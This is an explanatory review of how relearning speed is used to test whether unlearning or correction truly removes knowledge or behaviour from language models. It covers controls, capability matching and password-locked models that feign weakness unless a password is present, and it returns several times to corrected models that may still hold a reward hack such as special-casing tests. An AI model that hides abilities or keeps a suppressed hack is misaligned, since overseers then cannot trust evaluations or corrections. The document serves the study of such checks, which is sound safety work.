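Although a positive score is evidence of a trace, a model that has forgotten almost nothing can get a negative one. Zhou measured a score of −4.89 before the stream began and −2.72 after 25 steps. At those points, the model still knew the Learned facts very well, so it had little left to gain on them, while it had much more to gain on the Control facts. Between steps 50 and 250, the score stayed at about 0.18 to 0.21.

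### What the binding saved

At step 100, the savings of Learned over Control were 0.160, 0.209 and 0.162 nats in the three training runs, and all three confidence intervals lay above zero. The mean saving of 0.177 nats multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 1.2, which would raise a probability of 50% to about 54%.

The three-history version gave a similar figure, 0.170, though one of its three intervals included zero. Wrong facts had no advantage over Control facts (mean difference −0.002). It appears that practice with the question did not help the model learn the right answer, and that only earlier exposure to the right answer to that question did.

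The score is more certain than its conversion into training time, which gives a saving of 0.69 of an update, or 18% of the training needed for a never-seen fact. The savings in the three runs were 0.79, 0.78 and 0.51 of an update, and the interval for the second run reached slightly below zero. Zhou estimated the training needed for a never-seen fact from a separate pool of 192 facts, interpolating because the nearest measurements were after two and four updates.

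### What exposure saved

It would be easy to misread the 18% as the saving over a never-seen fact. Only the denominator comes from the never-seen facts, and the 0.69 is still the saving over Control. The full saving over a never-seen fact has two parts:

Fresh − Learned = (Fresh − Control) + (Control − Learned)

Each name stands for the number of updates needed. The first part is the number of updates saved by exposure to the names, words and format, and the second is the number saved by the binding. A tester who uses only a never-trained comparison measures the sum and may credit all of it to memory of the target. Using only an exposure-matched control gives the tester the second part but not the size of the first.

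In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition networks to transcribe German, then switched them abruptly to French, to imitate children who lose their first language after being adopted into another country. After 4,000 updates on French, the networks' accuracy on German was 25.9%. A decoder given shuffled recordings scored 25.4%, so the networks were getting almost nothing from the German audio. The researchers later taught these networks German again. They also taught German to networks that had heard only French and to networks that had switched from English to French.

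The German-first networks reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only ones, and in 12.8% fewer than the English-first ones. If the French-only networks needed 100 steps, the German-first ones needed 85.7 and the English-first ones about 98.3. Starting with a related language saved less than 2 steps, and starting with German itself saved more than 12 beyond that. The small English benefit could be chance, given the width of the confidence intervals. A simple classifier could pick out German speech sounds from the early layers of the English-first networks better than from those of the French-only networks, so the English-first networks did have something to transfer, but it made little difference to their speed.

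Plantinga and colleagues also exchanged layers between German-first and French-only networks. Exchanging the earliest layers shrank the advantage the most, which suggests that the trace was strongest there.

In this case, a never-trained comparison model would have given nearly the right answer. It would have been badly wrong in Marosi and Antal's chess experiment, where related practice alone reduced the data needed by over 90%. Training on English evidently helps a speech recogniser learn German much less than training on the rest of a chess game helps a model learn replies to check. Related exposure can account for anything from almost none to almost all of the saving, so both controls are worth running where the budget allows.

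The speech experiment also makes it harder to define "everything except the target". Its English-first networks had never been exposed to German words. In Zhou's experiment, the control is exposed to the word zoridium, because the word is part of the background and only the link is the target. For a lost language, the words and sounds are part of the target, so a control trained on them would already have some of it. If the control shares too much with the corrected model, the measured savings shrink towards zero even when the corrected model has kept a great deal. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand what the control can safely share.

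### Competing answers

The −0.002 for Wrong over Control is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Wrong history does two things. It gives practice with the question, which might speed up relearning, and it teaches a false answer, which might slow it down. Let b be the advantage from the binding itself, s the advantage from practice with the question, and c the cost of the competing answer. If the three simply add up, the results of the three-history version are

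Learned − Control = b + s = 0.170

Learned − Wrong = b + c = 0.171

Wrong − Control = s − c = −0.002

The third line follows from the other two, apart from rounding. Together, the lines show that s and c are about equal, but not how large they are. The binding accounts for all of the 0.17 if both are zero, but only 0.07 of it if both are 0.10.

The competing answer appears to have interfered. After adjustment for starting levels, the Wrong facts gained 0.026 to 0.054 nats less than the Control facts across the three runs, and they took slightly longer to reach 90%. Zhou therefore treats the comparison with Wrong as an upper bound on the savings. A control that practises the question without a consistent false answer would show how much of the 0.17 comes from the binding, but Zhou leaves that to later work.

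Nelson's shuffled pairs may involve interference too. If a student had learned 44 with BOOK and now has to learn it with CHAIR, any remaining memory of the old pair could make the new one harder to learn. This interference would exaggerate the savings, but it is less of a problem for Nelson's conclusion because it would be a sign that the forgotten pair had left a trace. In Zhou's Wrong history, the interference comes from a wrong answer that the researcher deliberately taught, so it is not evidence about memory of the right one.

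### Partial forgetting

The Learned facts still had part of their head start when relearning began. At step 100 of the stream, their log-odds were 0.38 to 0.43 nats above those of the Control facts, a gap more than twice as large as the savings. The estimator removes this difference in level, but facts that start higher might gain faster or slower.

To check whether the remaining head start explained the savings, Zhou fitted a line predicting each fact's savings from its head start. The predicted savings at a head start of zero were positive in every run. Zhou also fitted a smooth curve of gain against starting level for each history and compared the curves at equal starting levels. This gave savings of 0.222, 0.264 and 0.248 nats, higher than the unadjusted figures. Both methods need enough facts for which the two histories start at similar levels, and where these are scarce the result is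 an extrapolation. The head start probably doesn't explain the savings, but a test with complete forgetting would be more convincing.

Zhou tried to achieve complete forgetting by overwriting the facts with false answers at a high learning rate. This cut the head start to about 0.09 nats, but it also reduced performance to chance for both histories and raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to about 1,900. The histories matched because the model no longer worked, so Zhou excluded this recipe.

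The original plan was to test relearning only once models with the two histories behaved equivalently. As part of that check, Zhou set a limit in advance of 0.03 on the Jensen–Shannon distance between their answer probabilities, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. The distance never fell below about 0.042 in a working model. However, models that had the same history and differed only in their random seed were also 0.040 apart. The limit would have rejected even these models, so no control could have passed it. Before Zhou made this comparison, the training had seemed to be failing.

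By that measure, Learned and Control were almost as close to each other as two runs of the same training. However, they were never closest on both the distance and the log-odds at the same point in the stream, and Zhou doesn't claim they were equivalent. Anyone who requires a control to match a corrected model before the test should first train the same model several times and measure how much the copies differ.

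### Under one update

A saving of 0.69 of an update would make no practical difference to someone trying to bring a behaviour back. It is still evidence of a trace, because that requires only a reliable difference, and there is one in the log-odds in all three runs. The saving is small partly because a completely new fact takes only four updates to learn, so no saving could exceed four. A hack that takes hundreds of steps to learn would allow a larger saving, but Zhou cautions that the 18% is specific to this relearning recipe, so there is no reason to expect the same percentage for the hack.

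A larger difference between this experiment and a relearning test is that these models forgot the facts as a side effect of learning others, whereas a corrected model has been trained directly against the unwanted behaviour. That training can change relearning speed whether or not a trace of the behaviour remains. The closest precedent for this effect is in animal research.

### Fear and taste in rats

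In extinction, an animal that has learned to expect something unpleasant meets the signal again and again without the unpleasant event, until it stops reacting. Lattal, in *Behavioral and immunohistochemical characterization of rapid reconditioning following extinction of contextual fear*, studied how fast rats come to fear a chamber again after extinction. In one experiment, four groups of rats each received a single shock in chamber A, and they differed only in what had happened before:

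- The first group had received shocks in chamber A and then extinction there.
- The second had received the same treatment in chamber B.
- The third had spent the same time in chamber A without shocks.
- The fourth had spent it in chamber B without shocks.

In the test, the rats with a history of shocks in chamber A froze the most, which is how rats show fear. Rats with the same history in chamber B froze less, but still more than the two groups with no history of shocks. Those two groups did not differ, so time in the chamber alone did not speed up learning. If the only comparison had been with untrained rats, the whole fast return of fear would have looked like memory of chamber A. The results from the chamber B rats show that part of it came from earlier shocks and extinction, regardless of where they happened.

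Extinction can also have the opposite effect and slow relearning. In *Unexpected Post-CS Events During Extinction and the Slow Reacquisition Effect*, Dopheide, Smith and colleagues (2005) gave rats saccharin or coffee to drink, then injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill and puts them off the flavour. Nine days of the flavour without the injection brought their drinking back up. The injections then resumed. The control rats had acquired and lost an aversion to one of the two flavours, and were now learning an aversion to the other for the first time. The controls learned faster, and after two pairings the relearning rats still drank more of the flavour than the controls did.

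In 1986 Bouton reported that animals relearned an extinguished signal more slowly than other animals learned a new one, and later experiments found this mostly after long extinction. Lattal found fast relearning after both 2 and 12 extinction sessions, so the number of sessions alone does not determine how fast relearning is. The cause of the slow relearning is also unclear. One proposal is that the rats stop paying attention to a flavour that no longer predicts anything. Dopheide and colleagues tried to restore attention with an unexpected taste of vinegar at the end of extinction, but it made no difference.

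Lattal notes that the old behaviour often returns after extinction with time or a change of surroundings, without any new pairing. An animal can therefore relearn more slowly than a well-matched control and still have the original memory. If corrected language models are similar, negative savings against an exposure-matched control would not show that the correction removed the original learning.

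The rat experiments also suggest adding a correction to the control. The rats from chamber B and those with the other flavour had gone through extinction, whereas Zhou's Control facts had no equivalent of a correction. A control for a corrected model could learn a different, harmless habit and then go through the same kind of correction until the habit disappears. Its first learning of the target would then reflect both practice with the material and the general after-effects of correction. Whether harmless training on coding problems can serve this purpose for reward hacking depends on how much of the hack that training already teaches.

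## The view that models must be matched in capability and tested against known cases

Even a control that has had all of the corrected model's practice with tasks and formats can mislead the tester, because the correction may have damaged the corrected model. If training a coding model out of special-casing also ruins much of its ability to write code, the model will relearn special-casing slowly because it learns everything slowly, and a tester may conclude that the special-casing is gone.

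Researchers who hold this view want both a capability-matched control and a positive control, a model known to retain the target. If the test cannot distinguish the positive control from a model that never learned the target, slow relearning in a corrected model is not evidence that the target was removed.

### Collapse mistaken for removal

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, ran the same relearning test on eleven unlearned versions of the open model Llama-3.1-8B. Each version came from a different unlearning method meant to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. The researchers retrained every version for five passes over 50 documents from the forget set, then measured how far its accuracy had risen on multiple-choice questions about that knowledge.

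| Versions | General accuracy before relearning | Rise in accuracy on the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three that unlearning had hardly changed | 66% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Five that had changed but still worked | 61% to 65% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Three that had collapsed | 24% to 27% | 0 to 1.2 points |

Guessing gives 25%. Judged only by how much accuracy rose after retraining, the collapsed versions seem to have lost the target knowledge, but they could no longer answer general questions either. The versions that hardly changed gained nothing because they had forgotten nothing. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, deliberately produced the same misleading result by adding random noise to a model with 14 billion parameters. Its accuracy on hazardous questions barely changed, and retraining on harmless data did not raise it. By that measure, the noisy model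 looked more resistant to relearning than one treated with the best unlearning method they tried.

A model can still hold knowledge after its accuracy collapses. Ataee and Triantafillou also used gradient ascent to unlearn the target in another model, Zephyr-7B, and its accuracy fell to about chance on everything. Relearning from the 50 documents then raised accuracy on the target by 16.5 points and general accuracy from 26.3% to 54.5%, not far below the original 60.4%. Fifty documents on biology and computer security cannot have taught the model the many other subjects in the general test, so that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

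The researchers interpret this as the repair of a broken model rather than the return of the targeted knowledge. That distinction is hard to maintain, because repair alone doesn't explain where the model got its answers about the target. However, the experiment has no never-trained model to show how much the 50 documents could have taught, and two other collapsed versions of Zephyr stayed collapsed.

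### Repairing the model before the test

Chen and colleagues ran a clearer version of this comparison with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They used gradient ascent to make the model unlearn a tenth of the answers. This reduced its general score, which combines nine measures, to zero. Their comparison model, which had learned only the other nine tenths, scored 0.593.

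They measured what each model still knew by extraction strength, the share of an answer that a model can complete correctly after seeing the beginning. They then retrained both models on three different sets of answers.

| Retraining data | Extraction strength, collapsed model | General score, collapsed model | Extraction strength, never-trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.033 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
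| Forgotten answers only | 0.104 | 0.407 | 0.071 |
| Other answers only | 0.392 | 0.596 | 0.059 |
| Both | 0.486 | 0.601 | 0.070 |

A relearning test on the forgotten answers alone would have shown only a small return. Retraining on the other answers, which contained none of the target, brought back far more. It also raised the collapsed model's general score to 0.596, almost the same as the never-trained model's. The two models were then matched in capability, and neither had just seen the forgotten answers, so the gap between 0.392 and 0.059 is strong evidence that a trace of those answers remained in the weights.

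There are about nine times as many other answers as forgotten ones, so the amount of training may explain some of the difference between the rows, but it cannot explain the gap between the two models, which had the same retraining. Lee and colleagues took a similar precaution by repairing their noise-damaged models before testing how fast the models relearned.

### Comparing models at the same general score

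Another way to handle damage is to compare only models that perform equally well. Chen and colleagues did this for RMU and their own pruning method, which zeroes the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. With both methods at their usual settings, they retrained the models on a mix of forgotten and other answers. Extraction strength rose by 0.644 after RMU and by 0.059 after pruning. But the pruned model's general score was only 0.408, compared with 0.577 for the RMU model, so damage might explain some of its resistance to relearning.

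The researchers therefore varied the strength of each method and compared models with similar general scores. Near a score of 0.52, the rises were 0.304 for RMU and 0.156 for pruning. Near 0.45, they were 0.228 and 0.075. The elevenfold difference shrank to twofold or threefold, although pruning still did better wherever both methods produced a suitable model.

This comparison ranks the two methods but does not show whether either removed the answers. None of the matched models performed as well as the never-trained model, whose extraction strength rose by only about 0.01 after the same retraining.

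### Known cases

A positive control requires models whose contents the tester already knows. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, trained 30 models on a set of facts in various formats and another 30 on similar material without those facts. They then checked how well each of 12 measures of knowledge separated the two groups, using a statistic called AUROC:

AUROC = P(a > b) + ½ P(a = b)

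Here a is the score of a randomly chosen model that learned the facts, and b is the score of one that did not. A value of 0.5 means the measure cannot separate the two groups, and 1 means it always ranks them correctly. Extraction strength reached 0.92, while ROUGE, which counts the words a model's answer shares with the correct answer, reached 0.79.

Dorna and colleagues also recorded how much each measure changed when unlearned models relearned the facts. They compared this with the change in a never-trained model:

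R = min( change in the never-trained model / change in the unlearned model, 1 )

An R below 1 means the unlearned model regained the facts faster. A badly damaged model that regains almost nothing gets a perfect score of 1, so R is misleading unless such models are excluded. Dorna and colleagues exclude any model whose general performance has fallen by more than 20%, reasoning that nobody would use it. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) adopts the same two groups of models, and *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) extends the approach to multimodal models.

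These collections contain models that learned the facts and models that never did. A relearning test has to make a harder distinction, between a model that never learned a fact and one in which the fact is suppressed. Arsalan Kaleem added suppressed cases in *Compared to What?*. Kaleem invented 156 people and gave each a birth city from a list of 12. The models had to forget the cities of 48 people and keep those of 60, and the other 48 people appeared in no model's main training. The experiments used GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, and Qwen3-0.6B, with 596 million. Each came in three known states:

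- The present model learned all 108 cities and never went through unlearning.
- The never-trained model had the same number of passes over the data, but without the 48 people to be forgotten.
- The suppressed models started as copies of the present model and went through NPO with their lower layers frozen.

A language model passes its input up through a stack of layers. In one suppressed version of GPT-2, only the last of the 12 layers could change, and in another, only the last three. The layers below still computed exactly what they did in the present model. Any information about the cities in those lower layers must therefore have survived, even if the upper layers kept it entirely out of the answers.

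Kaleem compared the models only at checkpoints that met three conditions, which together form a matching band:

- accuracy on the forgotten cities is at most 0.15
- accuracy on the kept cities is at least 0.8 times the present model's
- perplexity on ordinary sentences is at most 1.2 times the present model's.

For each run, Kaleem used the earliest checkpoint inside the band.

### What the relearning test detected

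Kaleem's relearning test gives each model a fixed amount of training on the cities of half the forgotten people, then measures the rise in accuracy on the other half. A control arm trains the same model on people it never learned about, which shows how much any training of this kind would raise accuracy. Because the cities were random, learning one half reveals almost nothing about the other, so a clear rise above chance on the held-out half must come from something the model had learned before.

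Questions alone could not separate the suppressed models from the never-trained one, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.55 for the original wordings and 0.51 to 0.58 for paraphrases. The relearning gain separated them with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.80. This means a forgotten person picked from a suppressed model will have a larger gain than one picked from the never-trained model about 65% to 80% of the time, counting ties as half. Linear probes trained to read the city did somewhat better at the last layer, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89.

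The known cases also exposed faults in Kaleem's own methods. A padding error had made GPT-2 process prompts at the wrong positions, so the present model scored 38% on cities it had learned perfectly. The same error would have been hard to notice in a never-trained model, which is expected to score low. Kaleem had also used a rule that compared how far activations moved for forgotten people and for control people. On GPT-2 the rule rejected a method that provably erases all the information about the city that a linear classifier can extract, and on Qwen3 it accepted a suppressed model.

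To put different measures on one scale, Kaleem calculates a normalised position:

position = (model − never-trained) / (present − never-trained)

Each term is the average score on the measure in question. The never-trained model is at 0 and the present model at 1. These are the results for Qwen3:

| Model | Position by probes | Position by relearning gain | AUROC of relearning gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
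| Suppressed | 0.78 to 1.00 | 1.3 to 3.2 | 0.65 to 0.80 (with GPT-2) |
| NPO | 0.01 to 0.11 | 0.70 to 0.84 | 0.58 to 0.61 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 3.2 | 0.82 |

NPO and RMU appear from the probes to have removed the cities, but not from the relearning gain. Both measures had passed the test on known cases, but those cases involved only one kind of suppression, which left the lower layers intact. NPO and RMU can change the lower layers and may leave a trace there that a linear classifier cannot detect. Kaleem suggests that the weights are still close to the values that encoded the cities.

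The evidence is stronger for RMU than for NPO. With 48 people on each side, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.06, so each NPO result is less than two standard errors from chance. All three NPO runs were above 0.5, but Kaleem compared them with the same never-trained run. The other never-trained runs did not go through the relearning test, so nobody knows how much the test's results vary from one never-trained run to another.

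### Positions above 1

A position above 1 means only that a model gained more from relearning than the present model, which never forgot anything and has almost nothing to gain. The present model already gives the right city for every forgotten person, so relearning cannot raise its accuracy, while the RMU model starts below 15% and has plenty of room to improve. RMU's position of 3.2 therefore does not mean that it holds more than three times as much knowledge as the present model.

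The scale is also unstable because the present model gains little, so the denominator (its gain minus the never-trained model's) is close to zero. In an invented example, the never-trained model gains 0.02, the present model 0.07 and RMU 0.18, which puts RMU's position at 0.16 / 0.05, or 3.2. If another never-trained run gained 0.04, the position would be 4.7, and if it gained nothing, the position would be 2.6.

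The suppressed models are a better reference because they start from about the same accuracy as the unlearned ones. Kaleem uses them as the reference for GPT-2, where NPO gained 0.34 to 0.68 times as much as they did. Dividing one Qwen3 position by another gives the same comparison, because the unstable denominator cancels. NPO gained 0.2 to 0.65 times as much as the suppressed models, and RMU gained 1 to 2.5 times as much. On this scale, RMU relearned at least as well as models known to hold the facts, and NPO fell between those models and the never-trained one.

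### What to match

General accuracy is the easiest measure to match, but it can miss damage to knowledge close to the target. In Ataee and Triantafillou's experiment, RMU lowered Llama's general accuracy by only one point. But the RMU version answered only 58 of 100 ordinary computer security questions correctly, while the three hardly changed versions answered 79 to 82. A control matched on general accuracy would answer many more of these questions correctly than the RMU version, and its greater knowledge of computer security might make it learn the hazardous material faster.

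Matching perplexity has a similar weakness. Kaleem's NPO versions of GPT-2 met the perplexity limit, but NPO had also changed their predictions about the 48 people who appeared in none of the main training. For these people, the log-probability of the assigned city was 16 to 17 nats lower than in the never-trained model. NPO had evidently made city names less likely after such prompts in general, with little effect on perplexity on ordinary sentences.

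Matching models on one property can also undo a match on another. When Chen and colleagues compared their pruning method with an older one at nearly the same total change in the weights, the general scores were 0.366 and 0.499. They had to run separate comparisons to match on general score, depth of forgetting, number of pruned weights and size of the weight change.

A relearning test depends on how fast a model learns, and neither accuracy nor perplexity measures that directly. A tester could instead teach both models something new and unrelated, such as a list of invented facts, and use the result to adjust for general speed:

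adjusted ratio = (corrected / control, steps on the target) ÷ (corrected / control, steps on the new task)

Suppose a corrected coding model and its control both need 80 steps to learn to special-case tests, a ratio of 1. On the new task, the corrected model needs 200 steps and the control needs 100, a ratio of 2. The adjusted ratio is 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5, so the corrected model learned the hack in half the time its general slowness would predict. Without the adjustment, it would seem to have no savings.

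This adjustment assumes that damage slows every task by the same factor, but RMU's uneven effect on Llama suggests this often isn't true. The new task should therefore be close to the target without being part of it. For the coding model, this could be a harmless habit on the same kind of problem.

### The risk of an odd checkpoint

Selecting checkpoints because they match can leave the tester with unusual ones. Gradient difference never produced a checkpoint within Kaleem's band on either model. On GPT-2, RMU never did either, and one of the three NPO runs missed the band. On Qwen3, NPO qualified only after Kaleem raised the perplexity limit to 1.35, though one run would have met the original limit. RMU needed longer training on Qwen3 and then only just qualified, with a forget accuracy of 0.149 and a perplexity ratio of 1.195. If that accuracy covers six wordings for each of 48 people,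 it means 43 right answers out of 288, and one more would have disqualified the checkpoint.

The RMU result may therefore not hold for a slightly earlier or later checkpoint. Chen and colleagues' matched comparison has a related problem, because they had to use more damaging settings than usual to bring RMU's general score down to 0.52 or 0.45. When the target was only 1% of the authors, no RMU model scored near 0.45.

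Testers can reduce this risk by fixing the limits in advance, as Kaleem did with the original band, and by testing several checkpoints from each run. Lee and colleagues avoided selection by training their two students to copy the same outputs, but that method needs a never-trained model to copy.

### Password-locked models as positive controls

Besides freezing layers, researchers can make a model with a known hidden ability by locking that ability behind a password. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Without the password, one 7-billion-parameter model wrote code like a 1-billion-parameter model. A tester can use the password to confirm the ability is there, then see whether retraining brings it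 out without the password.

Fine-tuning usually recovered the performance hidden in password-locked models. On tasks that call for long answers, such as coding, a single good example was often enough to recover most of it, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. One worked solution could not have taught a model to program, so the fast recovery on coding is good evidence that the ability was already present. Password-locked models can therefore serve as test cases in which an ability is known to be suppressed. A relearning test that fails to detect the ability in these models is too weak to support a claim that an ability has been removed.

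Password-locked models may be easier to detect than a corrected model, though. Training with the password keeps the ability intact, while a correction never rewards a model for keeping the unwanted behaviour. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that a password is a very simple condition and that models may hide abilities in more complicated ways.

The speed also depends on how the lock was made. In a separate experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues trained networks of 18 million parameters to apply simple functions to strings of digits. They added the lock to some networks by fine-tuning and trained others with it from the start. The networks locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same extent, even though both kinds had learned the hidden ability. Fine-tuning with more locking data also made a network harder to unlock. A tester who compares a corrected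 model with a single, easily unlocked control could therefore wrongly conclude that the corrected model retains less of the ability, when it just has a stronger lock.

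## The view that no baseline is reliable enough

Greenblatt and colleagues found that two password-locked models can hide the same ability but differ up to fourfold in how much data it takes to bring it out. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) object more generally that relearning speed has no reliable baseline. Without one, a tester cannot tell from the number of steps or examples alone whether the facts were suppressed or removed. They still call relearning speed a promising measure and accept very fast relearning as evidence that unlearning failed.

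Some methods also slow fine-tuning without erasing anything. RepNoise, for example, adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material. Deeb and Roger retrained a model supplied by RepNoise's developers, using many combinations of learning rate and training length. Its accuracy rose to match that of the original model retrained in the same way. A tester who tried only one setting might have mistaken slow relearning for the removal of knowledge.

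### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger define removal without a comparison model. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it had dated from 1949, and the model had learned that instead. If unlearning removes the answer, the resulting weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases:

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights, and U is the unlearning procedure. I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other. Like Golatkar and colleagues' definition, this one lets the model keep whatever it could guess from its other knowledge.

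To estimate whether a model meets this standard, Deeb and Roger choose facts that nobody could infer from one another and unlearn all of them. They then retrain the model on some of the facts and test it on the rest. The retraining should undo a general tendency to withhold such facts. It cannot teach the model the test answers, however long the tester retrains or however many learning rates they try, so any answers that return must have been in the weights.

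Most of the experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Each dataset had five groups of 157 multiple-choice questions, four for retraining and one for testing. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates for six passes each and kept the best result. They used gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers to unlearn facts from pretraining. They used only models that had lost no more than 5% of their general accuracy. Retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy in every case.

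The 88% is relative to the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, so it accounts for practice with the question format but not for guessing. If the original model scores 65% on four-option questions, a model that only guesses would score about 25%, which is a recovery rate of 38%. A recovery rate of 88% would then mean 57% accuracy, about four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original score.

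Deeb and Roger also tried the test on a case of known suppression. They taught a model invented birthdays while freezing the upper half of its layers, then unlearned some of those birthdays while freezing the lower half. The lower layers therefore kept what they had learned, as in the suppressed models of *Compared to What?*. Unlearning cut accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

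### What later work found

Other researchers soon reported similar failures. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, restored almost all of the original performance by training on unrelated data. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes 3-billion-parameter models that scored 0% on forgotten facts. After retraining on a tenth of the facts, the worst-affected model scored over 60% on the rest.

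More recent unlearning methods hold up much better. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated Deeb and Roger's test on a similar Llama model. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for RMU and for a combination of newer techniques:

| Questions | Original model | RMU | RMU, retrained | New combination | New combination, retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
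| Computer security | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| Biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Dates of events | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

In *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast on dates. After retraining, models treated with five older methods scored 50.6% to 68.3%, while one treated with their own method scored 36.0%. Deeb and Roger's 88% therefore applies to the methods of 2024, not the best current ones.

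It is less clear that the newer methods remove anything. Xiao and colleagues divide a model's internal activity on the forgotten material into directions and rank them by their variance, σ². According to their theory, n steps of retraining reverse roughly this share of the unlearning along a given direction:

1 − exp(−cσ²n)

The constant c is positive. A direction with a hundredth of the variance needs a hundred times as many steps for the same recovery. The new combination concentrates unlearning in low-variance directions, so it may work by making the facts slow to recover. This possibility led Deeb and Roger to distrust relearning speed. Xiao and colleagues also argue that retraining updates average out along these directions, so an attacker could not reliably reverse the changes even with unlimited steps. Even if they are right, failure to recover a fact by this kind of retraining does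 not prove that the fact is absent from the model.

### The control this test needs

Deeb and Roger's test avoids counting steps, but it still needs a control to show that training on the retraining facts doesn't raise accuracy on the test facts in a model that knew neither. They checked this with the invented birthdays, using a model that had never learned any of them. The highest test accuracy they could get after retraining was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. On a group of 157 questions, that would be 49 right answers instead of about 39, which is less than two standard errors above chance. Retraining on some of the birthdays therefore teaches a model little, if anything, about the others.

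Recovery rates were also lowest on the birthdays. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy, although recovery after RMU stayed high. A model that has learned the birthdays gets nearly all of them right, so a rate below 35% means an accuracy not far from the control's 31.2%. These low rates are interpretable because Deeb and Roger had both a never-trained model and a model with known suppression for comparison on this dataset.

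An earlier mistake shows how much the test depends on its data. In the first version of the birthday set, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery after these two methods disappeared.

The 88% result has no equivalent control because it concerns facts that Llama learned in pretraining. It would be hard to find a capable model that has never read about twentieth-century events. For the hazardous-knowledge questions, Deeb and Roger relied on filtering out similar items, which cut the set from 3,260 to 785.

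Leakage can be hard to see in advance. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the invented authors in TOFU. They trained Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 of the questions, and its accuracy on the others rose significantly. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so none of the gain can have come from earlier exposure to TOFU. Some of it may have come from training on other questions about the same author, since there were ten per author.

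Retraining can also teach a model how to guess. According to *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), the right answer was the longest option for 52% of the computer security questions on which retraining raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the other questions. Retraining may have taught the model to prefer long answers.

### Baselines from small models

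Defenders of relearning speed can reply that matched experiments now supply the missing baseline. Lee and colleagues use an oracle, Zhou uses models with matched histories, and *Compared to What?* adds a never-taught control to a split like Deeb and Roger's. But none of these models has more than 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers controlled what each one learned about the target.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, built retrained references for 45 combinations of model and random seed, with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. One of their tests teaches an unlearned model the forgotten facts again, then measures how far its other outputs are from the original model's. They set a fixed limit on this distance, but the retrained reference met it in only 7 of the 45 cases. This supports the sceptics, since the model that ought to pass usually failed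 under a limit chosen without a reference.

Yang and Yeung also take a baseline from the unlearned model itself, using facts of the same kind that it never learned. They measure how much worse the model predicts each fact than the base model did, then compare the forgotten facts with the never-learned ones, since general damage should affect both sets. In separate trials, this screen rejected the model that still retained the facts in all 45 cases and accepted the retrained reference in 44. The screen uses output probabilities, but a tester could compare relearning forgotten facts with learning new ones in the same way.

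Passing the screen is weak evidence of removal, though. Of the 322 unlearned models that passed, only 28% showed equivalent behavior on forgotten and never-learned facts, within the researchers' tolerance. The screen also requires a base model from before the facts were learned. For facts from pretraining, developers of a large model usually have no such version and cannot afford to train one.

Developers could add invented facts to a large model and build matched controls for them, but the results may not carry over. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, the two methods that worked on the added birthdays failed on pretrained facts. Even the birthday result is uncertain. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, unlearning reduced accuracy on the birthdays only to 64.9% with gradient difference and 61.7% with wrong answers, and retraining raised it to 80.2% and 73.8%, respectively.

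### Whether an imperfect baseline still bounds the answer

The dispute turns on whether a tester can learn anything from a comparison model known to be wrong. Let R be the number of steps the corrected model needs to relearn the target, and B the number the comparison model needs. Let B\* be the number for an ideal comparison model, which would match the corrected model in everything, including damage from the correction, but hold no trace of the target. Then

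B − R = (B\* − R) + (B − B\*)

The measured savings, B − R, are the sum of the true savings, B\* − R, and the error, B − B\*. A comparison model that learns too slowly makes the error positive and biases the result towards suppression, while one that learns too fast biases it towards removal. Faults in the retraining can also bias the result.

| Fault | Effect | Bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The comparison model lacks practice with the format or related material | It learns too slowly | Suppression |
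| The comparison model is less capable | It learns too slowly | Suppression |
| The retraining data give away test answers | The corrected model improves without any memory | Suppression |
| The comparison model has seen some of the target | It learns too fast | Removal |
| The correction damaged the corrected model or made it resist fine-tuning | An unaffected comparison model learns too fast | Removal |
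| The retraining does not reach what the model hides | A trace produces no savings | Removal |

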